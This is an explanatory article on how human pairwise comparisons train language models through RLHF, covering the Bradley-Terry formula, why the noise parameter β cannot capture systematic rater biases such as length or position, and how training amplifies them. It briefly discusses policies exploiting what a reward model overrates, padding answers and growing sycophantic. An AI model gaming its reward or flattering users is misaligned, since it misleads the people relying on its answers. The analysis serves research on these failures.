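# Systematic biases in human comparisons of AI text, and why a single noise parameter misses them

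## How human comparisons become a training signal

A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, collect many of these judgments from people and use them to train and rank models. These people, called raters, may be paid annotators or users who click on the answer they prefer. Training on their judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

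The usual statistical model treats raters' mistakes as random noise and measures their size with a single number, β. But raters also err in consistent directions, such as favoring longer answers or answers that agree with them, and β doesn't capture such biases. How much harm they can do depends on how the comparisons are then used.

### From a click to a changed model

In *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert gives two chatbots the same request: "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." His chatbots came from rival companies, but in training both responses usually come from the model being trained or a close relative. There is no correct poem to check the responses against, and Lambert describes preferences as what developers use in such cases. He adds that people can reliably pick the better of two answers well before they could write it themselves.

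The rater reads both poems and answers on whatever scale the interface offers. Anthropic's early interface had eight points and no tie, so raters had to favor one response. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, let them declare a tie. Most of this detail is lost in training because, according to Lambert, almost everyone uses pairs labeled only "chosen" and "rejected", so a strong preference for poem A and a slight one leave the same record.

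Paid raters also work from written instructions. OpenAI published the ones for InstructGPT, an ancestor of ChatGPT, and they include pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. Such instructions set a standard, and a response's latent quality is its value by that standard. Nobody observes latent quality directly, but the rater's click is evidence about it.

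Developers next train a reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the score. They train it on many thousands of pairs of chosen and rejected responses, adjusting it until the chosen ones tend to score higher. It can then score poems, emails and medical explanations that no rater has seen. Developers use it because human raters are slow and expensive, while a reward model can grade millions of responses.

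Last comes the policy, which is the language model itself. It writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more probable. Left alone, this process would push the policy toward whatever the reward model happens to overrate. So developers subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, and a setting called the KL penalty weight, η, controls how strong the penalty is. (Some papers write β for this weight too. It has nothing to do with the β of rater noise.)

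*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring an agent's objective from comparisons between behaviours. The name RLHF came into use about a decade later. Some developers now skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, but the best-known method of that kind, which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, uses the same formula for human choice.

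### The formula

That formula is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two responses. The probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = sigmoid(β(r(A) − r(B))), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes one half, large positive numbers give probabilities near 1, and large negative numbers give probabilities near 0. The noise parameter β, which many papers call the rationality coefficient, multiplies the score difference before it enters the sigmoid. If A really is better, by a score difference of 1, the sigmoid's input is β.

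| β | Chance that the rater chooses A | Chance of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

At β = 0 the rater chooses at random. At β = 5, with a score difference of 1, the worse response wins about once in 150 comparisons. The score difference matters as much as β does. If it shrinks from 1 to 0.2, even a rater with β = 5 picks the better response only 73% of the time. Under this model, mistakes are most common when the scores are close, and they are as likely to favour a long answer as a short one with the same score.

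Training the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' observed choices probable. Suppose a rater chose poem A over poem B, and the untrained reward model gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.5. With β at 1, the model assigns that choice a probability of sigmoid(−0.3), about 43%. The loss for this pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.85. The training step raises A's score and lowers B's, with a strength proportional to the shortfall, 1 − 0.43 = 0.57. If A had already led by 2 points, the predicted probability would have been 88% and the shortfall only 0.12. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

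Raters disagree often enough to make the noise term necessary. In early OpenAI work cited by Kaufmann and colleagues, researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time on a summarisation task, and hired raters who had passed a screening test agreed about 72.6% of the time on instruction-following. These figures can be roughly converted into the model's terms. If two raters each pick the better response with probability p, and err independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 73% then puts p near 84%, which requires β times the score difference to be about 1.6. This calculation assumes that every pair has the same gap, which is certainly false, so only the order of magnitude means much. It also counts all disagreement as error, whereas Kaufmann and colleagues attribute some of it to the subjective nature of the task, since raters can differ in taste without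 either being mistaken.

### Where the formula comes from

Statisticians used this model long before it was used to train chatbots. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) trace it to a 1928 paper by Ernst Zermelo on rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is named, rediscovered it in 1952. In the statisticians' version, every item has a positive strength, π, and A beats B with probability π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). Setting each strength to e^(βr) gives the sigmoid formula.

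A year before Zermelo, the psychologist Louis Thurstone had approached the problem by modeling the judge's perception. In his account, each item has a true value, which the judge perceives with some random error. The judge then picks whichever item seems better at that moment. If the errors follow the normal distribution, the result is closely related to Bradley-Terry and is now called the Thurstone-Mosteller model. If they follow another bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly Bradley-Terry. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data almost equally well, so the choice between them matters little. This derivation also gives the plainest interpretation of β, which is smaller when the errors of perception are larger relative to the differences in value.

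Duncan Luce, another psychologist, reached the same formula in 1959 without mentioning errors. Under his choice axiom, removing an option doesn't change the ratio between how often people choose the others. For example, if people choose three responses 50%, 30% and 20% of the time and the third is removed, the first two keep their ratio of 50 to 30, so people choose the first 62.5% of the time. If choices always follow this rule, each option must have a fixed weight, and the chance of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of the available options. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

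It also follows that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. This is a strong assumption about people, but a very useful one, because it places responses on a single scale even when no rater saw them side by side.

The letter β and the talk of rationality come from a third tradition, in which researchers infer what people want from what they do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, model a person who instructs a robot as choosing each option with probability proportional to e^(β × reward). This is called Boltzmann rationality, after the distribution physicists use for the energies of particles. Jeon and colleagues apply it to demonstrations, physical corrections and even switching the robot off. Comparisons are the simplest case because the person has only two options and can see both.

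They also offer a reason to believe in the Boltzmann model. If a person's choices fall short of the best option by at most some amount ε on average, many patterns of choice are possible. The Boltzmann form is the one with maximum entropy, which means it assumes the least beyond that limit. A larger ε gives a smaller β, so on this reading β measures how far short of the best a person tends to fall. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call Boltzmann rationality the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and alignment research, although they argue for looking beyond it.

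Several lines of argument lead to the same formula, which must have helped its popularity, but convenience probably helped more. Kaufmann and colleagues single out the closed form. A line of algebra gives both the probability and its gradient with respect to the scores, and training a neural network requires a gradient. *From Approximation to Emergence* says plainly that the model gives a tractable likelihood for comparisons, and that using it does not commit anyone to the view that human values are really single numbers.

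*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the classical results for the Bradley-Terry model do not apply directly to reward models. In a chess league, each player has a separate strength and plays many games, and the classical theory explains when the estimates of those strengths converge. A reward model uses one network to score every prompt and response, with no separate parameter for each response, and a given response may appear in only one comparison. The score the network gives a poem it has seen once therefore depends on what it has learned from thousands of other pairs, including any habit their raters shared.

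### Why β is usually 1

Suppose raters choose A over B 73% of the time. A score difference of 1 with β = 1 explains this, but so does a difference of 2 with β = 0.5, or a difference of 0.2 with β = 5. Only the product of β and the difference enters the formula, so doubling all the scores and halving β leaves the prediction for every pair unchanged. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not help, because both sets of values give the same predictions for those too.

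Statisticians call such a parameter unidentifiable. Developers set β to 1 and let the scores scale up or down to fit. Lambert's course writes the formula without β. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes the convention explicit when it derives Bradley-Terry from a more general model, because the derivation assumes a logistic distribution with a scale of 1, and that scale is 1/β. Setting β to 1 fixes the unit of measurement but doesn't measure how reliable the raters were.

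The zero point is arbitrary as well. Adding 10 to the score of every response to the goldfish prompt leaves the differences between those scores unchanged. Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so the added amount can vary from prompt to prompt, and a poem that scores 3 is not necessarily better than tax advice that scores 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on pairs held back from training, its calibration and the behaviour it produces, rather than treating its raw scores as absolute values.

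To measure β, researchers need scores from a source other than the comparisons. In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues describe experiments in which Ghosal and colleagues (2023) collected people's feedback on calibration tasks with a known reward and used it to estimate β. They found that a good estimate improved what the system then learned. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that calibrating this way is not feasible for most tasks. A poem about a goldfish, for example, has no obvious known reward.

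Setting β to 1 moves rater noise into the scores. If raters behave as though β were 0.5, a latent difference of 1 becomes a score difference of 0.5 after training. In theory, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/η), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Halving every score therefore has the same effect as doubling η. Unless the developers rescale the scores, noisier raters produce a policy that stays closer to where it began.

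### Human comparisons in 2026

Developers now use two other training signals alongside human comparisons. Where a program can check the result, as with a mathematical answer or code that must pass tests, they can reward correctness directly. For much of the rest, they can use an AI judge, a language model that compares or grades responses in place of a person. Lambert lists the balance between human and AI feedback among the field's open questions.

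Laboratories publish little about that balance, but two of the largest, Anthropic and Google, still report using human preference data in their current documents, though neither gives quantities. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes workers hired through outside platforms who help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The September card for version 5.1 repeats the statement. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union last updated in July, lists "human-preference data" in the post-training data for the Gemini 3 Pro family, separately from instruction tuning and reinforcement learning data.

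It is harder to tell whether OpenAI trains on human comparisons. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers interactions from users of products such as ChatGPT and Codex, data created by vendors and experienced professionals, and synthetic data from other models. It has no separate entry for pairwise comparisons, which could fall under either of the first two categories. Lambert shows ChatGPT offering users two answers side by side, so OpenAI has at least had the means to collect comparisons. In its safety overview for the same model, OpenAI credits better alignment partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could equally mean grading by people, AI judges or automatic checks.

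Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at around $500,000, and buyers throw away much of the first batches while they work out what they want. Ranking finished models by human comparison has also become a business. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell comparison testing to companies.

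## What a noise parameter can and cannot represent

Suppose response A is better than response B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater with any positive β chooses A more than half the time. The input to the sigmoid is β times the score difference. Both are positive, so their product is positive, and the sigmoid of a positive number is above one half. As β rises from zero, the chance of choosing A rises from 50% towards 100%.

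When random noise is the only source of rater error, a developer can overcome any amount of it by collecting enough votes. For example, if two responses' scores differ by 0.5, a rater with β = 0.1 picks the better one only 51.2% of the time. But if 10,001 such raters vote independently, the majority picks the better response 99.4% of the time.

Some mistakes don't average out. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe the Linda problem, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. People are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description can't be more probable, but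 most people choose it. Asking more people would only confirm the mistake, and no β of zero or more can produce a majority for the wrong answer. Horter and colleagues object to a fixed β because mistakes like this are systematic.

### Adding a bias term

To describe such mistakes, the model needs an amount that pushes the comparison in one direction. Write q(A) and q(B) for the latent quality of the two responses, and b for the bias term:

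P(A over B) = sigmoid(β(q(A) − q(B) + b))

The term b represents the effect of something other than quality, and is positive when it favours A and negative when it favours B. Statisticians have long used terms like this for sport, where the home team usually has an advantage. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) describes the usual fix, which is to add a fixed amount to the difference in merit between the home and away teams, and extends it to other influences on the result. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives an example closer to rating text, a taste test in which people may prefer an item simply because it came first.

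Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg. One answer gives the time in a sentence, and the other gives the same time after four paragraphs of background on eggs. The short answer is better by 0.5 under the raters' instructions, but the raters' bias toward length adds 0.8 to the long answer's score. The short answer therefore trails by 0.3, and with β = 1 it wins sigmoid(−0.3) = 42.6% of the time. Without the bias term, the formula gives the short answer at least a 50% chance of winning for any β ≥ 0.

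| β | Short answer wins, no bias | Short answer wins, length bias of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 56.2% | 46.3% |
| 1 | 62.2% | 42.6% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 18.2% |

When raters have this bias, a higher β makes their labels worse. The most consistent raters, in the bottom row, choose the padded answer more than four times out of five. They also agree with one another about 70% of the time, compared with 51% for the raters with β = 1. A developer who screened raters by how often they agreed would keep the ones most likely to get this question wrong.

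Setting β to −0.6 reproduces the 42.6% without a bias term. But it would also reverse the predicted preference in every other comparison, including those between two answers of equal length, where these raters choose sensibly.

More votes don't help either. The padded answer wins the majority about 69% of the time with 11 independent votes and about 93% of the time with 101. With 1,001 votes, the better answer has roughly one chance in a million of winning. If the raters had been equally noisy (β = 1) but unbiased, 101 votes would have picked the better answer 99.4% of the time.

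A reward model trained on these votes would learn to score the padded answer 0.3 higher, and its predictions would match the raters' choices perfectly. The length bonus depends only on the response, so it can become part of the response's score. The resulting scores fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and odds still multiply along a chain of comparisons. So a good fit, even on pairs held back from training, does not show that the scores measure quality.

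### When the bonus belongs to a position

The effect is much milder if the bonus is attached to a position on the screen instead. If the true difference between two responses is 1 and whichever response is on the left gains 0.5, raters choose the better response with probability sigmoid(1.5), or 81.8%, when it's on the left and sigmoid(0.5), or 62.2%, when it's on the right. If the software puts the responses in random order, the average is 72.0%, compared with 73.1% without the position bonus.

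An analyst who knew the true difference and fitted β to the pooled choices would get 0.94. The raters would look slightly noisier than they are, which does little harm. A larger bonus could not make the worse response win more often overall. If the true difference is d and the bonus is b, the better response wins with probability sigmoid(d + b) in one order and sigmoid(d − b) in the other. Since sigmoid(d − b) equals 1 − sigmoid(b − d), the average of the two is above one half whenever d is positive.

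The match with noise isn't perfect, though. If the bonus is 2, a β of 0.45 fits pairs with a true difference of 1, but pairs with a true difference of 3 need a β of 0.61. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) models chess tournaments and allows the effect of order to be larger between stronger players. By analogy, the position bonus might differ between pairs of good answers and pairs of bad ones.

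All of this depends on showing the answers in random order. If a developer always shows the new model's answer on the left, and that answer is worse by 0.3, the position bonus of 0.5 puts it ahead by 0.2, so it wins 55% of the time. Because the bonus always goes to the new model, collecting more votes only increases confidence in the wrong ranking.

### Four forms of error

What matters about an error, then, is what it depends on.

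| Form of error | Example | What happens when many votes are pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Content shift | Longer answers gain 0.8 | The worse answer can win, and more votes make its win more certain |
| Position shift | The answer on the left gains 0.5 | Looks like extra noise if the order is random |
| Rater or session shift | One rater likes formal prose; another gets hasty late in the day | Depends on who rated, and when |
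| Random noise | A misread sentence, a slip of the mouse | Averages out |

Shifts that vary between raters are awkward because a minority can decide the result. Suppose 70% of raters judge the egg answers on quality alone, and the other 30% like long answers so much that length adds 3 to the long answer's score. The first group chooses the short answer 62.2% of the time and the second only 7.6% of the time. Overall, the short answer gets 45.8% and loses. If only 10% of the next batch of raters favor length this strongly, the short answer gets 56.8% and wins, though the answers are the same. The result can also change between a morning and an evening session with the same people.

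β was meant to represent random noise, but it assumes that errors become rare once the gap in quality is large. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes this model alongside another, in which the rater sometimes labels at random and otherwise follows the ideal probabilities. Suppose a rater stops paying attention on 20% of comparisons. With a true difference of 1, this rater chooses the better response 68.5% of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 0.78. With a true difference of 5, that β predicts 98% correct choices, but the rater gets only 89% right, because someone who isn't reading misses obvious errors as easily as subtle ones. A single β therefore fits this rater badly, though under both kinds of noise the rater still chooses the better response more often than the worse one.

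One cause can also produce more than one form of error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) places labels on a spectrum from stable preferences to answers with no preference behind them, which survey researchers call non-attitudes. If a rater without an opinion picks at random, the result is random noise. If the rater defaults to the answer on the left, the result is a position shift, and if the rater picks whichever answer looks more substantial, it is a content shift.

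### Why choices cannot separate a bias from a preference

In the egg example, we assumed that the short answer was better by 0.5. Someone who saw only the votes would know that raters chose the long answer 57.4% of the time. The short answer could be better by 0.5 and outweighed by a length bias of 0.8, or the long answer could be better by 0.3 with no bias. Both explanations predict the same split of votes, no matter how many times raters compare this pair.

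Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof simply uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour no matter what the person wants. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function compatible with the evidence.

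Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that looking for the simplest explanation does not rule out such planners, however silly they seem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. Some of the shortest explanations are absurd: the person wants nothing and happens to behave this way, wants only to perform each action they perform, or wants the exact opposite of what they seem to want and always fails. Given any reasonable account of someone's wants and biases, reversing the sign of both yields an account of nearly the same length that predicts the same behaviour.

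Realistic accounts are probably longer. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of that effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their argument is informal, and they label it a conjecture. Their formal setting also differs from RLHF, since it concerns deterministic behaviour in a sequence of situations. But the core of their argument requires only that behaviour have two unknown causes, which is true of a click on one of two answers.

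Hardly anyone thinks raters want the opposite of what they choose. People infer each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share some assumptions about what counts as a mistake that they did not learn from watching behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that one possible source is the idea that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This idea would restrict the biases a model may attribute to people.

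For comparisons of text, some of these assumptions are easy to accept. If a rater changes sides when the two answers swap places, position must have influenced the choice, because moving an answer doesn't change its quality. Choices recorded in both orders are therefore enough to measure a position shift. Assumptions about length are harder to accept because some readers want the extra detail, and the developer can't tell from the votes whether these raters did. The developer has to use another standard, such as the written instructions or a slower judgment by an expert, and decide that it overrides the rater's choice.

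Pooled pairwise choices also don't determine whether raters share the same bias or differ in it. In the mixed group above, 45.8% of pooled votes went to the short answer, and a uniform group in which length adds 0.67 for everyone would produce the same figure. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify the mixture of rater types, which requires rankings of at least three responses.

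*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response its own noise level as well as a score, but the scale of the noise remains unidentifiable even in this more flexible model. To identify it, the paper adds two anchors, which are fixed thresholds that a single response either clears or doesn't. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response clears the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time. If its scores are normally distributed, their mean must be 1 and their standard deviation about 1. In a simulation, the method recovered both quantities, while models trained on comparisons alone could not. However, it would not remove a length bias if the raters who judge the thresholds also favour long answers.

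### How much harm a wrong model does

Every model of raters is wrong somewhere, but some errors are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which concerns the general problem of inferring someone's goals from their behaviour, Skalse and Abate (2022) count an error as tolerable if the inferred reward still ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. Changing the scale of the rewards is tolerable by this standard. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt is also harmless, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

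*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that someone who assumes Boltzmann rationality but gets the noise parameter β wrong still recovers the right ordering, so a wrong β is tolerable. But a length bonus can change the order of two answers to the same prompt, because it differs between them.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked a different question: if the model of the person is only slightly wrong, is the inferred reward also only slightly wrong? They studied demonstrations, in which a person performs a task and an algorithm infers the goal, so their theorems apply to comparisons only by analogy. They measured the error in the model by KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. (The KL penalty in RLHF uses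 it too.)

In the worst case, a small error in the assumed model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues prove this for tasks with continuous actions. For any dataset and any margin of error, however small, they show that there is a possible person who stays within that margin of the assumed model everywhere, and whose most likely actions are exactly those in the dataset, yet whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. They construct this person by changing the behaviour only at the precise actions in the dataset. They consider such a person unlikely to exist, which seems right.

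The other theorem is more encouraging. It requires strong log-concavity, a condition on how the probability of each action responds to the reward. Roughly, if raising the reward for something starts to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action more likely again. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average KL divergence between the person and the model, so a more accurate model gives a tighter bound.

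Experiments by Hong and colleagues supported this. They simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated the role of chance. They also collected data from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers blended more of this real behaviour into their model, the error in the inferred reward shrank.

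A limit on the size of the error does not guarantee the correct order, though. In the egg example, raters choose the short answer 42.6% of the time, where a model without bias predicts 62.2%. The KL divergence between these two is only about 0.08, but the inferred difference in quality is off by 0.8, which is enough to rank the wrong answer first. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a single true reward, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

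Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found greater harm in simulation. They compared an algorithm given a simulated person's type of irrationality with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far ahead to notice. The algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one. Under the right model of the person, the walk would provide very little evidence about the distant reward.

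### How training enlarges a bias

Training optimizes for high-scoring responses instead of reproducing the proportions in the labels, so a 57:43 split that looks tolerable can lead a chatbot to pad its answers more often than the split suggests. The KL penalty weight η determines how strongly training optimizes for the score.

Rafailov and colleagues show why the best policy multiplies the starting probabilities by e^(r/η) and rescales them to sum to 1. Training maximizes the average reward r minus η times the KL divergence between the policy π and the starting policy π₀. Dividing by −η turns this into minimizing the average of log(π/π₀) − r/η. Up to a constant for each prompt, that average is the KL divergence between π and a distribution proportional to π₀ × e^(r/η). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is the distribution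 proportional to π₀ × e^(r/η).

For two responses to the same prompt, the rescaling cancels:

odds after training = odds before training × e^(reward difference / η)

The padded egg answer has a surplus of 0.3. If η is 1 and the policy started out equally likely to give either answer, the odds become e^0.3, or 1.35 to 1, which matches the raters' 57:43 split. Rafailov and colleagues used a default η of 0.1, which raises the odds to e^3, or about 20 to 1, so the policy gives the padded answer 95% of the time. Without the length bias of 0.8, the short answer's real advantage of 0.5 would make the odds 148 to 1 in its favour, so the bias shifts the odds by a factor of about 3,000.

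Real responses come in more than two versions, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula for how often a policy shows any given behaviour. Sycophancy is their subject, but the formula applies just as well to padding. Let p be the share of responses that show the behaviour before training. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/η) among those responses, m₀ the average among the rest, and Z the average over all responses. Training then changes the share by

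p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

If padded answers all score 0.3 more than plain ones and η is 0.1, a policy that pads half its answers ends up padding 95% of them, and one that pads 1% ends up padding about 17%. A policy that never pads stays at zero, because training can only make padding more common if the policy already produces some. The exponential also heavily weights extreme scores, so a few padded answers with very high scores can make padding more common even if padded answers score lower on average.

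Developers can also use a reward model without further training through best-of-N sampling, which means generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. This method uses only the ranking of the scores, so the size of a bias can matter less. If half the responses are padded and nothing else affects the score, a padded response wins 94% of the time with four samples, whether the length bonus is 0.3 or 0.001. In practice, other differences between responses also affect the score, so a small bias has less effect on which response wins than a large one.

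The 20 to 1 odds are a theoretical limit, because Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, which real training lacks. A developer could also raise the penalty weight, η. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for summarisation, which would reduce the odds in favour of the padded answer to 1.8 to 1. But a stronger penalty weakens real improvements along with the bias. A real advantage of 0.5 gives odds of 148 to 1 at the lower setting and 2.7 to 1 at the higher.

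## Length and formatting

The length bonus of 0.8 in the egg example was invented, but people do tend to choose longer answers and answers with more headings and lists. It is harder to say whether this is a mistake, because a longer answer often contains more of what the reader wanted.

### How strongly choices follow length

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) analyses votes from the company's own chat application. The application sometimes shows users two answers to the same message, one from the model they are already talking to and one from a rival model, with both names hidden. An answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users could also call both answers good or both bad. Excluding these ties, the longer answer won about three quarters of the votes, which corresponds to a shift of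 about 1.2 in the score difference.

Some of that shift may reflect real quality, since a model that writes more may also be better. Scale AI therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model with a strength for each language model, and adds three differences between the answers: length, amount of Markdown (the code that produces headings, bold text and lists), and loading time. Users still favoured answers that were longer, more heavily formatted and slower to load.

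These effects are large enough to reorder a leaderboard. Adjusting for length alone moves Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Adjusting for Markdown alone lifts OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, from ninth to fifth. Adjusting for loading time drops the slower "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh. This last adjustment is fair only if users were rewarding the wait rather than better answers that took longer to produce. Arena makes a similar adjustment for style on its leaderboard.

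Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found the same tendency in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people in 35 countries rated answers from 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis compares answers to the same message and controls for which model wrote each one and its position on the screen. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings added 1.9 points per standard deviation, and refusals and disclaimers subtracted 2.1. The best and worst answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart, so length alone was far from determining the score. The answers were also short, with a median of 57 words.

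In later turns of the same conversations, participants rated two answers from a single model. Length still raised the score, but only by 1.8 points per standard deviation.

Public preference datasets are weaker evidence of human length bias than they appear. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) compared chosen and rejected responses in 14 popular datasets and found that the chosen ones were generally longer. The researchers present this as a length bias in human labelling, but only four of the 14 datasets consist purely of human choices.

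| Who decided which response was "chosen" | Datasets |
|---|---|
| People | SHP, WebGPT comparisons, HelpSteer, LMSYS 55k |
| An AI model | Two versions of UltraFeedback, Prometheus 2, ELIX, and a set scored by a reward model |
| Nobody compared the responses | A version of Anthropic's HH data in which GPT-4 wrote the "chosen" responses; HC3, which pairs human answers with ChatGPT's |
| A mixture | Three collections that merge other datasets |

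Even the four human datasets record different things. LMSYS 55k contains votes from Chatbot Arena, while SHP infers preferences from the scores of human-written Reddit comments.

The skew toward longer responses in human data can be slight. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%.

### Why a rater might favour length

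Raters have to infer quality from the text, and length is a reasonable clue, since an answer that covers five causes of a headache needs more words than one that covers two. Chen and colleagues report that participants in PRISM perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, and answers with lists and headings as more helpful. Nobody checked these perceptions against the facts.

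Participants may not have noticed that length influenced them. When they rated their reasons for a choice, their ratings were closely associated with their impressions of the answer (a standardised association of 0.55) but hardly at all with its length (0.03). Someone who sincerely reports choosing an answer for its accuracy may have judged it accurate because of its length.

Length can also suggest effort. Scale AI similarly suggests that the loading-time effect may occur because users take a longer wait as a sign that the model is thinking harder. It adds that something it didn't measure could also produce the correlation.

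Hurried raters probably lean on such clues more. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to judge legal work written by Claude Opus 4.6. The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare two drafts and 4.7 minutes to score one draft against a detailed checklist. Yang and colleagues suggest that shortcuts such as picking the longer draft may account for part of the time saved. Lawyers chose the draft meant to be better, which was nearly always the longer one, 64% of the time when the drafts differed by less than about 340 words and 66% of the time when they differed by more than 960. They may have been responding to which draft was longer, with little regard for how much longer it was.

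Long answers also take longer to check. Suppose one answer makes 3 factual claims and another makes 12, and each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong. The short answer has a 14% chance of containing an error, and the long one has a 46% chance. A rater with time to check only two claims in each has about a 10% chance of finding an error in either answer. The two answers therefore look equally accurate to that rater, and the long one makes four times as many claims.

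### The case for calling it a preference

Hu and colleagues argue that length matters mainly because longer responses carry more information. They divide quality into desirability, which covers things like correctness and consistency, and "information mass", which they measure by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question. Pasting the same answer three times triples its length but adds almost no information mass. However, they tested the theory mainly with GPT-4 as the judge, and those results can't show what people value.

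Human choices also suggest that people like answers that are complete without being padded. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, gathered 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, many of them inferred from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. In a sample of 5,074, they tested which of nine qualities predicted the winner. Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41). Conciseness, measured by the density of content words, also had a positive weight (0.17).

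But length was not one of the nine qualities, and language models scored coherence and completeness. If those models give longer text higher completeness scores regardless of its content, a human preference for longer text would look like a preference for completeness.

Some people plainly want detail. Chen and colleagues searched PRISM participants' written comments and found that 24% asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, while 7% asked for a shorter one. The search caught only about a fifth of such requests, so the true shares are probably higher. These requests predicted ratings in the participant's other conversations. Chen and colleagues estimate that someone who asked for brevity in all their other conversations would give length almost no weight.

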